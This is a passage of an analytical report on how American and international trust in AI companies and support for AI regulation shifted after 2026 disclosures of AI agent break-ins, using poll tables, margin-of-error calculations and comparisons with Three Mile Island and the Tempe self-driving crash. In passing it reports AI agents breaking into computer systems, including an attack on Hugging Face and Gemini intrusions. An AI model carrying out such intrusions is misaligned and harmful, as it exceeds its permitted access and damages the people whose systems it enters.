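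After the disclosures, the Quinnipiac University Poll found in September that 45% of US adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", and 3% had a lot of trust. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that in November 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group the survey asked about. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

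| Survey | Interviews (2026) | Before the July disclosures? | Whom people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | Yes | US companies developing and using AI | 59% had little or no confidence |
| Veleonis | 2–4 May | Yes | Eight named technology companies | 59% chose none or were unsure |
| Laughlin | 6 May | Yes | AI companies | Net trust of −14 |
| Gallup | By mid-August | Uncertain | Businesses using AI | 27% had a lot of trust or some |
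| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | No | Leaders of AI companies | 74% had little or no trust |
| Pew Research Center | November | No | Leaders of technology companies | 33% had confidence |

Three of these surveys found distrust before the Hugging Face attack became public. The difference between 59% in February and 74% in September does not establish that distrust rose, because Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. People may think worse of a well-known billionaire than of a firm with thousands of engineers.

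Whether a poll finds net trust or distrust can depend on its wording. In April, Morning Consult asked whether people trusted each of ten AI brands, such as Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, to "do the right thing", and the average net score was +8.5. A month later, the same firm found a net score of −14 for "AI companies". People may like an AI product they use but still distrust the industry behind it.

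Many people also know little about the companies they are judging. Laughlin reports that 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in the spring and 44% had none of OpenAI. Yet unwire.hk reports that in a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, about 75% did not trust Anthropic's Amodei to handle AI responsibly, and about 70% did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman. Voters in the Veleonis survey viewed Amodei less negatively than Altman, with net ratings of −33 and −51. Some of the young people who distrusted Amodei had probably barely heard of him and were expressing a general distrust of AI executives. Such opinions could change quickly once people learn more.

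Distrust of AI companies also varies widely by country. Morning Consult found that ChatGPT's net trust score was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. These scores predate the disclosures, and they measure trust in the chatbot more than trust in its maker's ability to contain agents.

### Trust in the overseers

Americans have even less confidence in their government than in the companies. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Each sample had about 5,000 people, so the five-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce.

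| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 70% | 61% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 54% | 74% |

Republicans were 16 points more sceptical than Democrats in 2024, but Democrats were 13 points more sceptical in 2026. The obvious explanation is the change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites another Pew survey, from March 2025, in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Republicans had therefore become the more trusting party within about two months of Trump's return. That was too soon for people to have judged how well he regulated AI, so many of those asked about "the government" seem to be rating the president.

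The government's low score is therefore a poor guide to what people would think of a particular regulator. The next change of president could also reverse which party trusts the government more again, without any change in AI policy.

Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly in Ipsos's spring 2025 survey of 30 countries, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The global average was 54%. Singapore had the highest share at 81%, followed by Indonesia at 76%, while Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Great Britain (39%) were close to the American figure. These answers partly reflect how people feel about their governments in general, and some respondents may have answered cautiously in countries where criticism is risky.

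In the same season, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than Ipsos found. The difference may be because the firms recruit respondents differently and because Pew asked about effective regulation, while Ipsos asked about responsible regulation. In Pew's survey, 43% of Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to do so, 37% the United States and 27% China.

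Morning Consult found that the federal government had a net score of −28 on trust to use AI responsibly, the worst of the 16 groups and institutions it tested and well below the −14 for AI companies. But someone who objects to the government using AI for surveillance could still want it to inspect developers.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked more directly who should regulate AI. Navigator, a progressive polling project, had people pick the three bodies they would trust most:

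| Body | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) draws on interviews from 1–5 October, after most of the year's major disclosures and days after the White House accord. Even with three choices, only about one respondent in five picked the companies, which is weak support for self-policing. Many respondents also trusted neither political party on AI or were unsure which to trust.

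Independent experts appeal to people because they seem to lack a company's interest in profit and a politician's interest in power. However, they cannot enter a company or stop a model unless the company or the law allows it. The independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could study only the dates OpenAI chose. People who picked experts in Navigator's poll might be satisfied with the auditors promised in the White House accord, whom the companies would choose, or they might want a law that lets experts demand records. In the CNBC poll of young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to make the rules, 36% preferred an independent expert body and 8% wanted no regulation.

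### Why people who distrust the government want it to act

In the Veleonis survey, 58% of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI and 83% did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. At least 41% of voters must have held both views (58 + 83 − 100), which is at least seven in 10 of those who wanted more regulation.

If trusting a company means relying on it without being able to check what it does, people who distrust AI companies have a reason to want somebody to check. Research on other industries supports this. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people who distrusted industry were more likely to support limits on fossil fuels, and people who trusted the fuel industry were less likely to support rules on petrol. But this doesn't explain why distrust of the government doesn't deter people from wanting it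 to regulate AI.

Bullock and colleagues tested how the two kinds of distrust combine in attitudes to AI, using the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 American adults answered online between May and July. Respondents rated their trust in governments, AI companies and AI technologies, and how likely AI was to harm them, other Americans, future generations or the survival of humanity. They also rated their support for slowing AI development and for banning smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI.

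The researchers then estimated how strongly each attitude predicted support when the others stayed the same:

support = *b*₁ × trust in government + *b*₂ × trust in companies + *b*₃ × trust in AI + *b*₄ × perceived risk + personal characteristics

The study measured everything in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly how far a person's answer typically is from the average. The personal characteristics included age, sex, income, education and political leaning.

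| Effect of one standard deviation more of | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |

Perceived risk matters most by a wide margin. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk is associated with about 0.8 points more support for slowing AI on the survey's seven-point scale, while the same increase in trust in government is associated with about 0.25 points more. When the researchers left out perceived risk, trust in companies had a larger effect, −0.27 on support for slowing AI and −0.11 on support for bans. Much of the link between trusting companies and opposing restrictions therefore seems to exist because people who trust the companies see less danger.

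Someone who is one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust and one above average on perceived risk has predicted support for slowing AI that is 0.65 higher than average, or about one point on the seven-point scale. Low trust in government lowers this person's predicted support by 0.16, but low trust in companies raises it by 0.14, low trust in AI by 0.18 and high perceived risk by 0.49. Distrust of the government reduces demand for regulation, but the other attitudes that usually come with it increase demand by more.

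People who trusted governments more also tended to trust AI companies more (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match). On average, they were less keen to slow AI (a correlation of −0.28), because most of them trusted the companies and worried less. Greater trust in government predicted more support for slowing AI only among people whose other attitudes were similar.

That positive effect is the least certain part of the analysis. The measure of trust in government included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is different from trusting them to do it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the effect on both policies fell to 0.08, which was barely statistically significant by the usual standard. They had registered the survey's methods in advance but not these tests, so they had more freedom in how they analysed the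 answers.

The survey also cannot establish causation. Fear may lead people to support a ban, but people who already want one may also describe AI as more dangerous to justify it. The survey measured attitudes in 2023, when Biden was president and few people had heard of AI agents. Democrats have since lost much of their confidence in the government, yet 74% of them wanted more regulation in Navigator's October survey, compared with 61% of Republicans. The analysis is best used as a baseline for later surveys.

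Another explanation is that people who report little confidence in the government often mean that it is doing too little. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought it was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to HotHardware. Two months later, CBS News found that two-thirds of Americans expected that government policy would not ensure AI was used appropriately. People with these views can lack confidence in the government and still want it to regulate more. This explanation fits the polls well, though none of them asked people why they lacked confidence.

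The three grounds of trustworthiness apply to governments too, and Pew's 67% includes both people who doubt the government's ability and people who doubt its integrity. Which of these they doubt affects whether they have reason to want oversight. Suppose a developer's own checks would catch six of ten serious failures, and a slow, underfunded agency would catch one of the remaining four. Someone who thinks the agency has little ability can still sensibly want it, as long as it does not interfere with the developer's checks. Someone who doubts its integrity, and expects a president to use it against companies he dislikes, has reason to oppose it or to insist that a judge approve its orders.

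## How news of an accident changes opinion: theory and earlier cases

Americans distrusted AI developers before July 2026, so the disclosures that summer could have changed many minds or confirmed what people already believed. Social scientists have several theories about how bad news affects opinion, and each implies changes in different survey answers. Polls from before and after two earlier accidents, one at a nuclear power station and one involving a self-driving car, provide a rough test of those theories.

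### Attention

Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage influences which issues people think are important more than it influences their opinions on those issues. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and asked them to name the main issues regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts by subject. The more prominently the media covered an issue, the more often voters named it, with a correlation of 0.967.

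The match is almost perfect, but it covers only five main issues in one town at one time. Real events, such as the war in Vietnam, could have increased both the coverage and the voters' concern. McCombs and Shaw accept that their correlations do not prove agenda-setting, but they think it unlikely that the media were following the voters, because none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. They measured only salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others, and relied on earlier research for the claim that coverage seldom changes attitudes.

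If agenda-setting was the main effect of the 2026 disclosures, more people should have named AI as an important issue afterwards, but answers about trust and regulation should have changed little. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how researchers broadened the theory to include which aspects of an issue the news emphasises. A reporter could present the Hugging Face story as one about cunning machines or careless managers, and this might affect which dangers readers think of when a pollster asks them about AI.

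Downs, an economist, was more interested in how long attention lasts. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem suddenly becomes prominent, stays so for a short time and then fades from public attention while still largely unsolved, as Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, describes. The cycle has five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but most people do not.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
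3. They realise how much a solution would cost and who benefits from leaving things as they are.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or another issue takes over.
5. The problem receives only occasional attention, but laws and agencies created during the alarm may survive.

For AI, the drawbacks that become visible might be slower services, lost investment or a smaller lead over China. Downs's theory implies that public attention to AI should rise after the disclosures and then fall, even if agents keep breaking into computers. But he gave no timetable, which makes the theory hard to refute. If people are still paying attention after six months, a supporter can say the decline has not started yet.

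### Trust

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is easier to destroy than to create. His main evidence was a study in which 103 students rated how strongly each of 45 invented news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear plant. Bad news had much larger effects than good news. The only good news with a strong effect was that the plant had set up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut it down. The auditors in the White House accord have no such power over AI developers.

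Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a specific event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation gives the news little to report. People also find bad news more believable than good news, and once they distrust a company, they tend to avoid the contact that might change their minds.

It can be rational to lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Suppose a careful company has a serious breach in one year out of 20, a careless company has one every other year, and an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either. A breach is ten times as likely at a careless company (0.5 ÷ 0.05), so after one breach the observer should be 91% sure the company is careless. A year without a breach is only 1.9 times as likely at a careful company (0.95 ÷ 0.5), so it would take four such years to offset the breach and return the observer to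 even odds (1.9³ is 6.9 and 1.9⁴ is 13.0).

Slovic also denied that public ignorance or irrationality caused conflicts over risk. His study is weaker evidence of how far trust would fall, because the students were predicting their reactions to hypothetical events. If he is right that trust is easier to lose than to gain, trust in AI developers should have fallen after July and stayed low despite Anthropic's review of its own tests and OpenAI's pauses in training. However, trust was already low in February, so it had less room to fall.

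### Focusing events

An accident can also change policy without changing most people's opinions. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, sudden calamities that make the public and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often demand solutions. Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), set conditions for an event to have this potential:

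- It is sudden and fairly rare.
- It causes harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible.
- The harm is concentrated in one area or among one group of people.
- Policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events, such as major accidents, change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then compete, with some trying to draw more people into the argument and others trying to keep it small. Campaigners succeeded after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, helped by having proposals ready. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the accident.

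The attack on Hugging Face was sudden, and although it did little damage, it showed that worse was possible. Such an attack seemed rare in July but much less so by November, after OpenAI had disclosed incidents in batches. The condition about timing fits the year's events badly, because developers usually knew first. Google, for instance, had about seven weeks between hearing of Gemini's break-ins and confirming them publicly, plenty of time to prepare its account.

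Birkland (2018) argued that the political scientist John Kingdon's original idea of a focusing event was too broad. If every alarming news story counts as one, the theory cannot explain why some accidents lead to laws and others do not.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. More than 100,000 people left the area, but the accident caused no apparent harm to anyone's health. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, from *Resources*, the magazine of a Washington research institute, compares more than 40 polls taken in the ten months after the accident.

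The best of these was a Harris poll tracking question on whether to build more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by one point just afterwards. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, but opponents briefly moved ahead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident. By January 1980, supporters led by 12 points.

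If each poll had about 1,200 respondents, the margin of error on a change in the lead was about 8 points. The initial fall, the recovery by August and the overall fall from 26 points to 12 are therefore all too large to be chance. The overall fall is equivalent to about seven people in every 100 switching from support to opposition.

Opinions about safety changed much less. Harris found that 28% considered nuclear plants "not so safe" in October 1978 and 30% did in the week after the accident. The share who thought the plants very safe fell by five points, but more people chose "somewhat safe". Agenda-setting theory fits this result well, since nearly everyone had heard of the accident and few had changed their view of the danger. It fits the fall in support for new plants less well. People may have thought the danger no greater than before but become less willing to accept it.

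Resources suggests two reasons why the lasting change was small. Supporters of nuclear power could point to emergency systems that had worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Opinion had also been turning against nuclear power before the accident. In October 1978, 56% opposed a nuclear plant in their own community and 35% did not mind one, and the split was almost identical just after Three Mile Island. Existing distrust of AI developers may have limited the effect of the break-ins in the same way.

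People judged Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, more harshly than nuclear power itself. Majorities in several polls accused the company of concealing the danger. Without a similar question from before the accident, we cannot tell how much trust the company lost.

People were also poor judges of how much they had changed. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* reports a poll in which 42% said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and another 42% said it had not affected their opinion. The Harris figures imply a much smaller net change. Some of the first group had probably opposed nuclear power all along and used the question to say so, while others had become less keen without changing sides. To measure the effect of the AI disclosures, pollsters should therefore ask the same question before and after the news, rather than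 ask people whether it changed their minds.

The same news had different effects abroad. Opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden but hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, according to Resources' *The accident heard around the world*. In France, opposition had been declining since 1977 and if anything kept falling after the accident, although 76% of the French called it serious or catastrophic.

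The long-term effect of Three Mile Island is disputed. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that support for new plants fell only three years later, because the energy crisis had ended and people no longer saw a need for them. Bisconti works for the nuclear industry, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the immediate fall in the Harris poll, though it may be right about why support failed to recover later. In 1999, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported 45% support for nuclear energy, ten points lower than in 1989. Gallup found Americans evenly split in March 2019, with 49% on each side. The Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters had also happened by then, so these figures are weak evidence of Three Mile Island's own effect.

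New rules came fairly quickly, even as support for nuclear power was recovering. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, allowed no new plant to run at full power until August 1980. It required better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and expanded a programme that stationed its own inspectors at plants. The industry also founded a body to inspect its members. But the Christian Science Monitor's *What's happened since TMI* quotes Richard Pollock, an anti-nuclear campaigner, as saying a year after the accident that it was "almost as if Three Mile Island never occurred".

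The commission could act because Congress had already given it power over every reactor in the country. No American agency had comparable power over AI developers in July 2026, so the speed of the nuclear rules is a poor guide to what would happen with AI.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA) had been asking American drivers whether they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

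Fear of self-driving cars had been falling before the accident. In January 2018, *A Majority of U.S. Drivers Still Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* (Korosec, 2018) reported AAA's estimate that 20 million more drivers would trust a self-driving car than a year before. The share who were too afraid to ride in one had dropped from 78% in early 2017 to 63% in December. It rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*), and was 71% in AAA's next annual survey (Los Angeles Times, 2019, *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds*).

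| Survey question | Before the accident | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of support over opposition to new nuclear plants (Harris) | 26 points | 1 point | 19 points in August 1979, 12 in January 1980 |
| Nuclear plants are "not so safe" (Harris) | 28% | 30% | No comparable figure |
| Too afraid to ride in a self-driving car (AAA) | 63% | 73% | 71% in early 2019 |

With samples of 1,000 drivers, the margin of error on the rise from 63% to 73% would be about 4 points, so the rise was probably real. It also lasted for most of a year, unlike the initial shock after Three Mile Island. This fits Slovic's view that people are slow to regain trust. But the accident may not have caused the whole rise. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* notes that a Tesla using its semi-autonomous Autopilot system was also in a fatal crash that March.

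A bigger problem is that fear fell by 15 points in 2017 without any event nearly as dramatic as the accident. If the December figure was unusually low by chance, some of the rise in April was just a return to normal. Two surveys before an accident are much better than one, but still too few to establish how much opinion normally moves.

Uber immediately stopped its tests in four North American cities, Pew Research Center reports. Arizona's governor then suspended the company's permission to test there. Congress passed no law, despite the ten-point rise in fear. A bill on self-driving cars had passed the House of Representatives in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate, partly because some senators thought it too weak on safety. California had already decided to allow tests without a human driver, and it began accepting applications two weeks after Herzberg's death. In 2021, federal regulators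 ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Three Mile Island led to an evacuation and the Tempe crash had a named victim, but the AI incidents of 2026 were computer intrusions. The two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed them. Television crews had no damaged building to film, and few viewers could have told whether they lived near the danger. These differences suggest a smaller reaction to the AI incidents.

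Other differences could make the reaction larger or longer. Harris and AAA each measured the effect of one main accident, while the AI disclosures continued from July to November, and each new disclosure could renew attention as it faded. Many people also knew little about AI companies and had never heard of AI agents, so their opinions may have been less settled than opinions about nuclear power in 1979.

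An incident without a victim can still become a public issue. *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2024) argues that a technical fault matters politically when people find it troubling and form a public that can force a company to act. On this view, the response to a break-in depends heavily on who takes up the story and what they say is wrong. A breach of a government health database could therefore attract more attention than a technically more serious attack on a platform that only programmers use.

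The survey questions differ as well. AAA asked drivers about getting into a self-driving car, which is a personal decision. People can refuse to use a chatbot, but that would not protect them from an AI agent that breaks into their bank. Someone frightened by the AI incidents therefore has more reason to demand a law than someone who can stay out of a self-driving car, although pedestrians such as Herzberg could not opt out either.

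### Experiments with AI news

A poll taken after an accident also reflects other events since the previous poll. In 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, a revolution in Iran caused an oil crisis that made nuclear power look more useful. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads which news. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in everything except what they read, so any clear difference in their answers must come from the reading.

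The largest experiments on AI news concern warnings about extinction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, which had over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms to society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe did.

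The strength of a "no reduction" result depends on the sample size. With 1,200 people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 0.08 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/1,200 + 1/1,200)). Experiments of this size could miss a very small distraction but would probably detect a large one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, accepts the result as evidence about individuals. It adds that talk of catastrophe could still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which an experiment on readers cannot test.

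Messages about dangers to people's everyday lives may do more to get them involved in politics. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that public concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. A break-in at Hugging Face is neither an extinction warning nor a threat to most people's jobs, so the study gives little idea of how people would respond to it.

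Experiments on reports of real AI break-ins are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from older work on public agencies. In *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) gave people invented news stories about how an agency handled citizens' worries. In two of their three experiments, readers thought the risk was greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. If readers react to AI news the same way, a developer that hides a break-in could make its models seem more dangerous as well as damage its reputation.

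More information does not necessarily produce more support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analysed survey answers about European Union rules and found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the rules. This did not translate directly into support for legal requirements, which depended more on whether people thought the existing rules were adequate. The analysis cannot establish causation, but it is another reason to measure attention and support separately.

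An experiment on the Hugging Face attack would understate the effect of the news because some participants would already know about it. Suppose that hearing the news raises support for compulsory audits from 50% to 60%, that 70% of participants have already heard it, and that reading it again makes no difference. Support would be 60% in the group that reads about the attack and 57% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50) in the group that reads something else. The measured effect would be three points, although hearing the news for the first time raises support by ten. Researchers could reduce this problem by using an incident that few people have heard of, or by running the experiment on the day of a disclosure.

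Experiments also force people to pay attention. Someone who would normally skip a story about cybersecurity has to read it and then answer questions about AI a minute later, before the developer has replied or a friend has dismissed the story. This can make the effect of one article look larger than it would be in ordinary life. But months of coverage could have a much larger effect than one article, since people would hear the story repeatedly, talk about it and see politicians take sides, though they could also get bored. Researchers can test whether the effect of a single reading lasts by questioning the same participants a month later, but by then many of those given something else to read may have seen the news.

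## Whether opinion moved after the disclosures of 2026

After the disclosures, many more Americans wanted the government to make AI a priority, but their opinions of the technology hardly changed. Agenda-setting theory predicts this pattern. It is hard to tell how much of the change the break-ins caused, because the public was also hearing about a resignation, an election campaign and a long dispute over data centres.

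### Questions repeated in the same words

Since March 2026, Ipsos has asked Americans for Reuters what impact AI is having on society. The May questionnaire (Ipsos, 2026) has five answer options, from very positive to very negative, with "mix of positive and negative" in the middle. The Straits Times gives the results for August and September. In early October, Ipsos repeated some questions from August 2025, and Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports registered voters' answers. *對AI疑慮升高？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, adds the sample size and a question about war.

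| Question | Before July 2026 | After the first disclosures | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 35% (15–18 May, 1,271 adults) | 36% (August), 39% (17–20 September, 1,277 adults) | +4 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (19–23 March, 1,397 adults) | 53% (published 30 September) | −2 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters/Ipsos) | Roughly the same as in October (August 2025) | 62% (30 September–5 October, 3,526 registered voters) | About 0 |
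| The government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (same October poll) | +8 |
| There should be more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (1–5 October) | +6 |
| AI is among the top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator) | 7% (December 2025) | 11% (August), 16% (September), 21% (1–5 October) | +14 |

The 39% in September was the highest in the Reuters/Ipsos series on society, so no earlier month can have been above 38%. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) lists three polls between 29 July and 31 August, one of which produced the August figure. All three began at least a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, so people had had time to hear the news. By the August poll, the share with a negative view had therefore risen by only one point since May.

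The Straits Times says that everyone who chose neither a positive nor a negative answer in September was unsure or did not reply. This is probably a mistake, because in May 54% chose the mixed answer and only 2% skipped the question. The mixed answer also makes the question less sensitive to bad news, because someone who likes using a chatbot but is alarmed by the break-ins can choose it both before and after hearing about them.

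Quinnipiac's question has a different weakness. It is about people's day-to-day lives, which an attack on a platform for programmers hardly affected, so a respondent could become much more worried about AI agents without changing their answer.

The question about AI getting out of control is the one most closely related to the incidents, and its result was about the same as 14 months earlier. The share could have fallen in between and then recovered, but there is no sign of a large, lasting increase. Opposition to letting AI choose military targets rose between the same two polls, probably more because of the fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026 than because of break-ins during software tests.

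Navigator Research recorded the largest change. It asks people to choose five issues from a list, so AI can gain only if other issues lose. The share choosing AI had tripled by October, which put it in the middle of the list, level with crime and taxes. People still chose the cost of living (61%) about three times as often as AI, and jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%) about twice as often.

Some other comparisons are not reliable evidence of a shift after the disclosures. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% on whether AI is moving too fast come from differently worded questions. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in 10 adults in the Bentley-Gallup survey thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. However, Gallup may have finished its interviews before the first disclosure.

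### How much of the change could be chance

To test whether opinion really moved between two polls, a statistician compares the change with its margin of error. If the first poll finds a share *p*₁ among *n*₁ people and the second finds *p*₂ among *n*₂ different people, the margin on the change is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

For the rise from 36% in August to 39% in September, suppose both polls had 1,277 respondents:

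1. For August, 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 is 0.000180.
2. For September, 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 is 0.000186.
3. The sum is about 0.000367, and its square root is 0.0192.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.038, or 3.8 points.

The three-point rise is smaller than its margin of error, so it could be due to chance, but opinion may still have changed. The true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven.

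The reported rise from 35% in May to 39% in September is only slightly larger than the margin of 3.7 points given by the same formula. Ipsos reports that weighting increased the variance of its May results by 7%, and a similar increase in September would raise the margin to 3.9. The published percentages are also rounded, so the unrounded rise could be anywhere between three and five points.

September's result also calls for caution because it is the highest in the series, and the highest of several results is usually high partly by luck. If opinion had stayed at exactly 36.5% and Ipsos had asked the question in each of the seven months from March to September, each result would typically have been off by about 1.3 points, and the highest of the seven would have been about 38.3% on average. September's 39% is only slightly above that.

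Quinnipiac's results are also compatible with a small change in either direction, but they make a large increase in pessimism unlikely. The March poll's margin of error was 3.3 points, including the effect of weighting. If September's was similar, the margin on the change is 4.7 points, so the true change is probably between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three.

The rise of AI as a priority in Navigator's surveys, from 7% to 21%, is too large for chance to explain. If each survey had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 14-point change would be 3.0 points. Even with 50 respondents each, it would be about 13 points. Sample size matters more for the individual steps between surveys, but with 1,000 respondents each, those steps also exceed their margins of 2.5, 3.0 and 3.4 points.

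Navigator's six-point rise in support for more regulation is less certain. If each poll sampled 1,000 people, the margin of error on the change would be 4.2 points. Weighting made Quinnipiac's margin in March about a quarter wider than the simple formula gives, and widening Navigator's by the same proportion would bring it to 5.3 points. The rise is probably real, but it could be quite small.

### What had already changed before July

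Opinion of AI had become more negative well before the break-ins. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by four points, while the share with no opinion fell by seven, so many people may have been forming a first opinion rather than changing an existing one.

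All of the nine-point rise between April 2025 and September 2026 had happened by March 2026, before the summer's news.

A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the share rose 13 points.

Other surveys suggest that opinion then levelled off. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in what Americans expected AI to do to jobs or the economy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 42% of 1,330 people surveyed in February and March expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years. The figure fell to 39% among 1,320 people in the center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), but the margin of error on the change is 3.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

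Annenberg conducted its second survey between 16 June and 19 July, so nearly all respondents answered before Hugging Face announced the break-in, and all answered before OpenAI admitted its part. If Annenberg repeats the question, it will have a good baseline for measuring the combined effect of the disclosures.

An existing trend cannot easily explain Navigator's results on priorities. The share who put AI in their top five rose by four points from December to August, an average of half a point a month, and then by ten points in about two months, or five points a month. Without a result from between December and August, nobody can tell whether the first four points came gradually or all at once in late July.

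The same argument does not work for the rise in support for regulation, because Navigator compares October only with December, so the whole increase could have come before July. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the government was doing too little to regulate AI had already risen from 69% to 74% in the year to March.

### What else happened that autumn

There was also other news about AI between August and October. Some of the other possible causes came too late to explain the early results, and others had already been in the news for months.

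Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, so his resignation cannot have affected any August figure, but it could have contributed to the September and October results. Ipsos interviewed people about a week after he resigned, when his warning was still recent.

The effect of the developers' own calls to slow down is harder to separate from that of the incidents. Employees published their open letter in July, the month of the first disclosures. Amodei published his September essay within days of Coxon's resignation, so monthly polls cannot separate the effects of the two.

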